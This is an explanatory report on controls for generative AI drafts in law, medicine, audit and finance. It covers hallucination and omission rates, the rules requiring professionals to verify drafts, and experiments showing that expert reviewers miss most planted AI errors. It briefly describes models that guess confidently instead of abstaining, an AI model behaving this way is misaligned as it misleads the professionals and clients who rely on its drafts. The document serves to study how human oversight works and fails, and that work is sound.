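# Expert review before release and fine-tuning after it as controls on generative AI in regulated professional services

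## What is a review gate, and which errors must it stop?

A review gate is a point in a workflow that an AI draft cannot pass until a qualified person has checked and approved it. Review gates matter most in regulated professional services, such as law, medicine, audit and financial advice, where a licensed person or firm answers to a regulator. Professionals in these fields now use generative AI to draft letters, research memos, clinical notes and reports, and the licensed person remains answerable for that text. How well a gate protects the client depends on how often the drafts contain errors, what kinds of errors they are, and how many of the faulty drafts the reviewer stops.

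### One letter from request to release

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a solicitor whether she can leave her lease early. The solicitor types the question into the firm's drafting system and attaches the lease. The system searches the firm's files and a legal database, then sends the most relevant passages to a language model, which drafts a two-page letter. According to the letter, the lease has a break clause, the tenant must give six months' notice, and a court decision supports this reading.

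The letter is still a draft, and the system will not send it yet. The solicitor reads the break clause in the lease, looks up the decision, compares the letter with the rest of the file, corrects a date and approves the result. The letter then goes to the client, and the system stores who approved which version. The gate is the step between drafting and sending that blocks the letter until the solicitor approves it, so if the solicitor does nothing, the letter is not sent.

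In sampling review, the firm checks only a chosen share of its outputs, usually after release. For example, a partner might read one letter in twenty at the end of each month. This can reveal a recurring fault, but the shopkeeper may already have acted on a bad letter. A person who only monitors the system watches volumes, complaints and alerts and can switch the system off, but she does not approve individual letters, and they keep going out unless she intervenes.

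People use "human in the loop" for all of these arrangements, so the phrase is a poor guide to what a firm does. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) use the clinical version of the phrase both for doctors who label every sentence of a note and for a future in which automated evaluators do most of the checking and doctors inspect a sub-sample.

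### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word or word fragment is to come next in a text. Developers adjust its internal parameters, usually billions of numbers, until it predicts a very large body of existing writing well. To generate text, the program selects a word or fragment, adds it to the text and calculates again. Nothing in this loop checks whether a sentence is true. Citations to real and imaginary judgments have the same form (two names, a volume, a page, a year), so a program that has learned the form can produce either.

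A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its sources but is presented as fact. Hallucinations are hard to detect from the wording, because a trainee who has not read a case will often write about it vaguely, while a model writes just as fluently when it is wrong. The model's stated confidence also helps little. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) asked GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, to choose from a list what a cited court decision had held and to state its confidence. When none of the listed answers was right, the model still picked one 60% of the time, and its stated confidence in those wrong picks averaged 91%.

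The way developers score models partly explains this. Demir cites Kalai and colleagues, who argue that training and testing reward guessing. If a right answer gets a point and "I don't know" gets nothing, a model that always guesses will outscore one that sometimes outputs "I don't know".

Retrieval is one of two common ways firms adapt a general model to their work. The system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to answer from, as the drafting system did with the lease. This changes the model's input but not its parameters. The search can still return a wrong or outdated document, and even with the right one, the model can write something the document doesn't support.

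Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen examples, which changes its internal parameters. A firm might fine-tune a model on several thousand approved letters so that later drafts follow its house style and usual structure. The fine-tuned model is still not a database of the firm's files, and it can still hallucinate. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23–25% across four models that summarised stroke-procedure reports. Most of the hallucinations were errors about which side or blood vessel doctors had treated.

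### Five kinds of error

Invented sources are the best-known error. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, collected examples from American court filings. In one, a litigant without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist. An attorney in Pennsylvania attached the name of one case to the database number of another. This error is harder to catch, because a reviewer who looks up only the number will find a real decision and may check no further.

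The second kind of error is misdescribing a real source. An attorney in a defamation case cited *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a genuine Pennsylvania decision, for the rule that a plaintiff must show the precise defamatory words, but Liu and colleagues note that the decision contains no such ruling. These errors are common. Demir cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and in 933 of them someone had cited a real authority for something it does not support. Confirming that the source exists catches none of these errors. The position paper *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) similarly argues that a real citation does not make a legal claim reliable.

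Sometimes a draft contains a statement that the client's own file does not support. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of three commercial AI scribes, programs that turn a medical consultation into a draft clinical note. In one telephone consultation, the doctor mentioned being unable to examine the patient, as would normally happen at this point, but the note included a physical-examination section describing the rash. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note listed an aspirin allergy. A later doctor might withhold aspirin from a patient who urgently needed it.

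An omission is a material fact, warning or exception that the draft leaves out. Fox and colleagues found notes that contained the doctor's advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis. If every sentence in such a note is true, a reviewer who checks each one against the file will find nothing to correct. The reviewer can find the omission only by starting from the file and checking that the draft includes each material point.

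The last type of error is wrong judgement on correct facts. An audit memo might state the terms of a three-year service contract accurately, then book the entire fee as revenue in the first year. A real example comes from *VLAIR* (2025), a test of legal research tools by the American evaluation company Vals AI. One question concerned remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed broker. The lawyers in the comparison group recognised it as a securities question and scored 100%. The AI products treated it as a real estate question or missed the right provisions, and scored between 3% and 80%.

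Only the first three kinds are hallucinations. A detector that flags unsupported statements, however good, leaves omissions and poor judgement to the reviewer.

### How often legal tools go wrong

A Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in commercial legal research tools' answers to 17% to 33% of queries. The tools already used retrieval, and vendors had marketed some of them as hallucination-free. These figures are now dated, and later tests have produced more mixed results.

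In July 2025, Vals AI collected answers to 200 American legal research questions from three specialist AI products, from ChatGPT and from lawyers working without generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing where it came from. The AI products scored 78–81% for accuracy and 74–78% overall, which also counted sources and presentation. The lawyers scored 69% overall, but fewer of their answers scored zero. They tended to write short answers that lost marks for missing elements.

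Evaluators gave each answer between zero and three points for accuracy, so an average of 80% could mean that one answer in five scored nothing, or that three in five lost a single point for a small slip. Subtracting 80% from 100% therefore doesn't give the share of faulty answers, and the two cases would create very different workloads for a reviewer.

The choice of products also limits the result. Harvey and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel were among the tools in Vals AI's earlier report of February 2025, which covered tasks such as summarising documents and extracting data from them (LawSites, 2025), but neither took part in the published legal research test. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* mentioned the absence of the market leaders in its headline. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took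 the test and then kept its results private.

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) is the better source for a true share of faulty answers. It compares eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) research systems, each pairing a search method with a language model, on 317 questions about the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR) and a national civil code. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and counted those that the evidence contradicted or failed to support. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one such claim, and most of the affected answers had exactly one.

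The same systems have much lower error rates when errors are counted by claim. Only 1.5% of the GDPR claims made by the system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 were unsupported, yet 20% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. These figures are consistent because an average answer contained about 18 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, roughly 24% of answers would contain at least one. A vendor's error rate per claim is therefore different from the share of a firm's letters that would contain an error.

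The best results also depended on which questions were asked. On the civil code, the GPT-5 system made errors in 8% of its answers to the benchmark questions and in 34% of its answers to a new set written by an independent legal expert. The systems had particular trouble with questions based on a false premise, such as one that asked how the GDPR requires companies to file assessments in a public registry, when it has no such requirement. The expert's set included 26 false-premise questions about the GDPR, and the systems each gave faulty answers to between 3 and 14 of them. These were research systems, and the newest model they used was GPT-5, so the figures do not apply directly to a commercial product in late 2026.

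Invented citations have not declined steadily with newer models. Liu and colleagues gave eight successive ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting requests and checked more than 8,000 case citations in legal databases. About 25% were false for the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o version and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These figures count only non-existent cases and mismatched names, so the full error rate could be higher. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so reviewers have more to check. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found similarly uneven results for academic references. The invented share fell from 45.3% to 11.4% between two small OpenAI models but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two small Anthropic models.

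Demir's main experiment tests how generative models answer when the right source is missing. He removed the correct court holding from 1,670 multiple-choice items and added the option "none of these". Six models still picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The results point to a risk of error when retrieval fails to find the governing case, but the rates don't estimate errors in ordinary research, because he designed the items to elicit wrong answers and ran the models at low reasoning settings.

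### Clinical notes, and the gap in tax

Asgari and colleagues ran the largest sentence-by-sentence check of AI clinical notes. GPT-4 wrote 450 notes, covering 25 mock consultations under each of 18 set-ups, and 50 doctors compared the notes with the transcripts. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the 12,999 note sentences and found that the notes omitted relevant material from 3.45% of transcript sentences.

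Even at these low rates, around 35% of notes would contain at least one hallucination if hallucinations fell at random, because notes averaged about 29 sentences. The doctors graded 44% of hallucinations and 17% of omissions as major, meaning that they could change diagnosis or treatment. But omissions were so much more frequent that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. A gate built to catch only hallucinations would therefore have missed most of the major errors in this study.

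The set-up mattered as much as the model. One revised prompt produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. Adding a step to extract facts from the transcript first, however, led to 25 major hallucinations. The evidence is narrow because it covers one older model and 25 staged consultations, and the researchers work on a commercial note-writing product.

Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three deployed AI scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. The rate was 24.8% excluding invented identities and dates, which a link to the patient's record might have prevented. AI models proposed candidate errors, and other AI reviewers, instructed to refute them, rejected about nine in ten. Two clinicians then checked small samples and upheld 32 of 33 findings.

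They also judged all 13 rejected candidates in their samples to be errors, which suggests that the strict procedure discarded real errors. When Fox and colleagues replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of candidates that passed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. An error rate therefore means little without the rule used to count errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

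Harder tasks fall towards the upper part of that range. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, stand-alone models that recommended stroke treatment had a mean hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. Using several cooperating models reduced these rates to 20.6% and 24.5%. Human drafts contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison in which reviewers flagged hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician-written notes.

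Tax and accounting seem to have no public test on this scale. In *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, Shoeibi, DeGange and colleagues describe types of error, including superseded rules, ignored exceptions and invented figures. An accountancy firm that wants to know the error rate in its own drafts would probably have to measure it.

### From error rate to residual error

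Residual error is the share of all released outputs that are still wrong after every check. It follows from the error rate of the drafts and the detection rate, which is the share of faulty drafts that a reviewer recognises as faulty and stops or corrects:

**residual error = error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

As an illustration, if 5% of 1,000 drafts are faulty and a reviewer catches 70% of the faulty ones, she catches 35 of the 50 and the firm releases the other 15, a residual error rate of 1.5%. This calculation assumes that her corrections are right, that she introduces no new mistakes, and that the firm releases the corrected drafts along with the rest.

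In theory, halving the error rate reduces the errors left after review as much as halving the share that the reviewer misses. In practice the two may not change independently, since a reviewer who rarely finds an error may stop looking hard for one. The residual error rate also depends on how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues obtained error rates of 28% and 97% from the same notes by using different counting standards. With a detection rate of 70%, the residual rates would be 8% and 29%.

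A single detection rate also does not show which errors get through. Suppose that 20 of the 50 faulty drafts contain an invented source and 30 contain an omission, and that the reviewer catches 95% of the invented sources and half of the omissions. She releases one letter with an invented source and 15 with omissions. Adding a citation checker that caught every invented source would only reduce the total from 16 to 15.

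## Which rules require a professional to check the work before it is released?

Most rules on checking professional work are older than generative AI, and few of them describe a mandatory check before release. They make a particular person or firm responsible and leave much of the method open. They also mix three duties that are easy to confuse.

Approving a draft means permitting its release. Verifying it means comparing its contents with an outside source, such as a statute, a judgment or the client's file. Answering for it means bearing the consequences if it is wrong, which may include a fine, disciplinary action or a claim for damages. The shopkeeper's solicitor verified the letter by reading the lease and looking up the decision, then approved it, and still answers for it. But these duties don't always go together. A partner can approve a letter after a glance, a paralegal can verify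 every citation without authority to release anything, and a firm can answer for a letter that nobody checked.

### Law: from reasonable inquiry to reading every case

In American federal trial courts, the main rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure (*Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*), which requires an attorney to sign every pleading, written motion and similar paper. By presenting the paper to the court, the attorney certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence or probably will after further investigation.

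The rule does not specify how to carry out the inquiry, but sincerely believing that a fake case is real is no defence. In 1991 the U.S. Supreme Court, in a case about a client who had signed a court paper, described the signer's responsibility as personal and impossible to delegate, and applied an objective test of reasonableness. At that time, judges could sanction the attorney who signed but not the attorney's firm. Under the current text, the firm normally shares responsibility for a violation by a partner, associate or employee.

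Rule 11 applies only to court papers, so it does not cover a letter of advice or a contract. It also excludes discovery, the exchange of evidence between the parties. An opponent who wants sanctions must give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper, so a lawyer can sometimes correct an invented citation after filing it. But the judge can start sanctions proceedings without waiting for the opponent.

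The American Bar Association (ABA), which publishes model ethics rules for lawyers, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. The opinion is advisory, and the amount of checking it recommends depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate against the originals does not necessarily have to check the rest by hand.

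The ABA is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must review AI output before submitting it and correct false citations, misstatements of law or fact, and any failure to include controlling authority. Checking only the citations in the draft is not enough, because that would not reveal a missing authority.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, went further on citations in March 2026. In *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, Judge Bush (2026) wrote that no court paper should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that a lawyer has not personally "read and verified", a phrase he took from a California appeals court. Taken literally, the phrase rules out checking only a sample of the citations or merely confirming that each case exists.

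The statement was part of the court's reasons for sanctioning two lawyers for more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations. The court based the sanctions not on Rule 11 but on an appellate rule against frivolous appeals, which covers careless lawyers as well as dishonest ones, and on its inherent powers, which require bad faith or something equivalent. LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) points out that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced the citations. The lawyers had refused to say whether it had. In a later case, *United States v. Farris*, a lawyer admitted that he had not adequately checked an AI-drafted brief, and the Sixth Circuit restated lawyers' duties when they use AI.

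In England, the duty to verify extends to advice. In the leading judgment, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey and Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court said that lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before using them in professional work, whether in court or to advise a client. The duty therefore covers the shopkeeper's letter, although Rule 11 would not cover a similar letter in the United States. The court's examples of authoritative sources were the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable legal publishers.

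A lawyer who relies on a colleague's AI research has the same duty, as does one who relies on a trainee's work. The High Court also requires managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers, who may never see the draft, to take practical measures to ensure that their lawyers comply. Judges may ask at future disciplinary hearings whether they took those measures.

Solicitors remain accountable for work that others do on their behalf. A lawyer who puts false citations before a court will probably be referred to the regulator, and the judges thought that public criticism alone would rarely be enough. The lawyer is in contempt of court only if they know the material is false or lack an honest belief that it is true, so carelessness alone is not contempt.

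### Finance: approval depends on the size of the audience

The rule for American brokerage firms comes much closer to requiring review before release. Their industry regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), sets it out in *2210. Communications with the Public*, usually called Rule 2210. A registered principal, meaning a supervisor who holds the relevant licence, must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA, whichever comes first. A communication counts as retail if it goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Some retail communications are exempt from approval.

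A letter to one client is correspondence, the category for communications to 25 or fewer retail investors, and falls under Rule 3110, FINRA's general rule on supervision. Firms must have procedures for supervising and reviewing correspondence, but InnReg's *FINRA Rule 2210 Explained* notes that a principal does not always have to approve it before use. Firms can focus their reviews on riskier messages and do many of the reviews after the messages are sent. An AI-drafted description of a fund might therefore need approval if it went to 26 investors in a month but not if it went to 25.

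The content standards apply to both groups. A communication must be fair and balanced, and it must not omit a material fact if the omission would make it misleading. A firm can therefore be held responsible for an omission in a letter that no principal had to approve. A principal's approval also does not prove that anyone traced each figure to its source, because Rule 2210 does not prescribe a method of verification.

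In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on 9 July, FINRA proposes relaxing the approval requirement. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, says the proposal would replace compulsory approval before use with risk-based standards. Firms would write their own procedures for deciding which retail communications need approval first, much as they already do for communications with institutional investors.

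According to AltsWire's *FINRA Proposes Ending Mandatory Pre-Use Review of Retail Communications*, FINRA considers the current rule difficult to apply to social media and AI-generated content because firms can produce and distribute so much of it so quickly. That is a good reason to doubt that principals can read everything carefully, but a weaker reason to release more material unread, since more drafts at the same error rate means more faulty ones. FINRA asked for comments by 11 September 2026, and the current requirement remains in force unless a final rule replaces it.

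### Audit and medicine

A firm auditing a company listed in the United States cannot let the client use the audit report until an engagement quality reviewer has approved its release. The reviewer is a partner or someone of similar standing who does not lead the audit. Auditing Standard 1220 of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American audit regulator, sets this rule and requires the reviewer to evaluate the audit team's significant judgements and conclusions. The review focuses on wrong judgement rather than on whether each sentence has a source.

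The international standards have a similar structure. Under International Standard on Auditing 220, the engagement partner, who leads the audit, must review the documents on significant matters and judgements before dating the report. International Standard on Quality Management 1 requires the firm to have a quality management system, and a companion standard covers reviews by a second person. These reviews are compulsory for audits of listed companies and wherever the law requires them, and firms must also arrange them for other audits that carry enough risk. The engagement partner remains responsible even if the second person approves the work.

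These reviews focus on significant matters, so an AI-drafted memo about a small balance may not reach either senior reviewer. A more experienced member of the team would usually check it instead. The guidance attached to Standard 220 also warns auditors about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking.

Medicine relies more on the individual signature. In Britain, the General Medical Council holds doctors responsible for any prescription they sign, including repeat prescriptions for drugs a colleague first chose. American hospitals that participate in Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, must have the person responsible for a service authenticate the entry in the patient's record.

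Neither rule requires a clinician to compare an AI-drafted note with a recording of the consultation, so a signature shows who accepted the note but not how closely they read it. If an error such as the invented aspirin allergy harms a patient, the clinician may face a negligence claim or disciplinary action, and the hospital may be liable as the employer. For controlled drugs in the United States, the dispensing pharmacist also shares responsibility for ensuring that the prescription is proper.

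| Work | Who must check | What they must check | Before release? | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal court filing | Signing attorney | Legal and factual basis; each citation, according to the Sixth Circuit | Yes | Attorney, and normally the firm |
| English legal advice or filing based on AI research | Lawyer who uses the research | Accuracy against authoritative sources | Yes | Lawyer; leaders answer for firm-wide measures |
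| Brokerage communication to more than 25 US retail investors | Registered principal | The whole communication | Yes, with exceptions | Firm and responsible supervisors |
| Brokerage letter to 25 or fewer | Reviewers under the firm's procedures | Messages that the firm selects by risk | Not always | Firm and responsible supervisors |
| Audit of a listed company | Engagement partner and quality reviewer | Significant matters and judgements | Yes | Partner and firm; reviewer for the review |
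| Prescription or clinical note | Signing clinician | Safety and accuracy, by professional standards | Yes for prescriptions; timing varies for notes | Clinician, and often the employer |

None of these rules sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum residual error. Compliance with most of them depends on how the professional behaved. A lawyer who makes a reasonable inquiry but misses an error may have complied with Rule 11 even though the error reaches the court.

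### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a separate rule on human oversight, Article 14, which applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. It mainly requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

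Article 14 requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much, which it calls automation bias. People who know about this tendency may still fail to resist it, and the article does not require providers to measure how many errors they catch. Article 15 does require providers to declare the accuracy of the system itself.

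Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output, and it has no such requirement for professional drafts. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows some exceptions for police, border and asylum work.

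Many professional uses fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The Act lists systems that help judges research and interpret facts or law, and similar systems for arbitrators and others who resolve disputes outside court, but not a law firm's tool for drafting client letters. Among financial uses, it lists assessing an individual's creditworthiness and pricing life or health insurance, but not writing ordinary investment letters or audit memos. A listed use can also fall outside the category if the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

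In medicine, whether AI software is high-risk depends mostly on medical device law. Software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment will often be high-risk, because an outside body must assess it before sale. An AI scribe that only records and summarises a consultation may not be, depending on the purpose the manufacturer sells it for. The Act itself lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use.

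The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A European law firm's duty to check a letter therefore currently comes from professional rules, and for most drafting tools this will still be true after both dates.

### Does a duty to check give false comfort?

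Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. They defer to bad algorithmic advice and override good advice. Yet an agency can use the promise of oversight to justify adopting a faulty system, then blame the overseer when it fails. Green proposes that before adopting a system, an agency should have to show that the system is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed oversight, and submit that case to public review.

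Green's argument applies unevenly to professional drafts. Much of the research he draws on concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will return to court, where the official cannot look up the right answer when making the decision. A lawyer can look up a case, so lawyers are able to meet a duty to read every citation if they have the time. Green's objection is much stronger for omissions and poor judgement, where there may be nothing in the draft to look up. A principal or doctor who signs such a draft may be vouching for an untested ability to find errors.

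The best defence of the professional rules is that they make someone answerable for the work. Clients usually cannot check the work, and a rule that makes a firm liable gives them someone to pursue even when the reviewer fails. Such a rule also gives the firm a reason to test a tool or refuse to use it. Shared liability under Rule 11 and the High Court's demands on managing partners make it harder to put all the blame on the person who signed.

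Liability does not guarantee careful checking, though. Bush justified the $15,000 penalty for each lawyer in *Whiting* partly because smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate", since similar cases kept arriving. Courts see only the failures, so the number of cases does not show how many false citations lawyers caught because they feared a sanction. But the cases do give reason to doubt that a signature means someone has read the sources. A firm that presents expert approval as a reason to trust its AI drafts needs evidence of what its reviewers catch, and none of the professional rules compared here requires it to collect any.

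## What do expert reviewers catch, and what do they miss?

A firm cannot learn its reviewers' detection rate by counting the errors they correct, because that count leaves out the errors they miss. Researchers therefore put known mistakes into otherwise plausible material, give it to qualified people and count how many mistakes go undetected. The clearest experiments of this kind have tested doctors.

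### Four planted errors in a doctor's inbox

Biro and colleagues came closest to testing real expert review before release in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025). They studied patients' online messages to clinics, which doctors increasingly answer with the help of AI drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area each received 18 messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending" them to a fictitious patient. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed them.

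Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four AI-drafted replies. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

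Each error was missed by 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to a brief by the medical reference service epocrates. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis case. On average, physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and one of the 20 corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A record of edits is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer checked the text.

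In a survey afterwards, 95% of the same physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload, 75% that they were safe to use and 70% that they were accurate. A clinic that evaluated its review process by asking these physicians would have been reassured, even though they had just missed most of the errors.

The study is small, so five catches out of 20 are statistically compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. Four errors cannot represent everything that goes wrong in a doctor's inbox, and physicians have less reason to be careful with a fictitious patient than with a real one. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the results don't show how often they would have made similar mistakes when writing replies themselves.

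Doctors may also behave differently at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that in live pilots clinicians used few of the drafts and had to edit nearly all the ones they used. That suggests more scepticism than Biro and colleagues saw. But the pilots commonly measured how much text clinicians changed, and a doctor who shortens a reply and softens its tone may still leave a wrong dose in it.

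### Doctors who consult a faulty adviser

In 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the physicians had access to unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

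Three assessors who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers on the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the faulty-advice group.

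The 14-point average loss understates the drop in scores on the faulty cases, because only three of the second group's six cases contained a planted error. If the whole loss came from those three, scores on them fell by about 28 points. Consultation was also voluntary. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some in the second group probably never saw the errors.

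However, the comparison group had good advice, and the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference could come from losing useful help in three cases rather than from being misled. The trial's registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, also lists 50 participants, six more than the results include. And the physicians had advice at hand while making a diagnosis, whereas an expert reviewing work before release starts from a finished draft.

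A second trial gave 72 physicians with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, physicians who also saw accuracy warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone, so at least some of the misses were avoidable.

An experiment with radiologists found much larger effects, although it involved no language model. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build confidence. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often radiologists gave the correct rating:

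| Experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct. A practice that tested its reviewers only on correct suggestions would have seen almost no difference between beginners and experts. The AI product was fictitious, and the researchers made its suggestions wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the results are not estimates of error rates in a working clinic.

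### Law, audit and finance

No comparable detection rate is available for practising lawyers, auditors or the principals who approve brokerage communications. Some firms may have run planted-error tests privately, but the public experiments in these fields mostly address related questions.

The nearest result in law comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 127 law students worked on six realistic assignments without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval. Both tools improved the overall quality of the work in four of the six assignments. But LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that the work students submitted contained 11 hallucinations with o1-preview and three with Vincent AI. Schwarcz and colleagues concluded that Vincent AI did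 not add hallucinations beyond those in work done without AI.

These 11 errors remained after the students' own checking. Nobody counted the errors the students removed, so the share they caught is unknown. The results also come from students using tools from 2024.

Another trial touches on whether people can tell when AI has made their own work worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes how about 100 students at the University of Minnesota wrote a legal memo without AI, then had 20 minutes to revise it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Weaker memos often improved, but according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, some students who began with stronger analyses ended up with worse ones. Those students had read the sources and written the better version themselves, yet they kept changes that made it worse. The short time limit may partly explain this, and the researchers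 advise lawyers against using AI when they are tired or rushed.

In audit, Gies Business (2026), the University of Illinois business school, describes two experiments on how far auditors rely on AI-supported advice from specialists. In one, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skills and others about their weakest before working through an audit case. The researchers measured reliance and confidence, not whether auditors found mistakes. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters proposed two further experiments. They predict, but have not yet shown, that automating part of an audit will make auditors less motivated and worsen their judgement on a later task. Neither project shows how often auditors catch a faulty audit memo.

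A detection rate from medicine would be a guess if applied to these professions. A lawyer can check a citation against a database, but a doctor may have no such reference for interpreting an ambiguous description of symptoms. An auditor judging when to recognise revenue has a problem closer to the doctor's.

### Automation bias

People accept bad suggestions from colleagues as well as from machines, so a fair test of automation bias must change only the supposed source of the suggestion. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, attributed to either a person or an AI. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

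When the score was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the objective mark if they believed an AI had given the score. This belief made no detectable difference when the score was too generous. The teachers thought the AI was more capable when it was harsh, and this perception, together with their view of its responsibility, explained more than half of the effect. So a firm can't assume that automation bias adds the same amount to every error. Reviewers might defer more to a severe-sounding AI memo than to a lenient one, although nobody has tested that with legal or financial text.

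Trust can also grow with use. Researchers at the University of Wollongong describe "verification drift", in which a user's early caution gives way to misplaced trust in polished answers. *The siren's song of GenAI*, published in the Australian legal journal LSJ, adds that checking AI text is tiring and sometimes takes more time than the AI saved. A lawyer who has checked 50 citations and found them all sound may understandably skip the next one.

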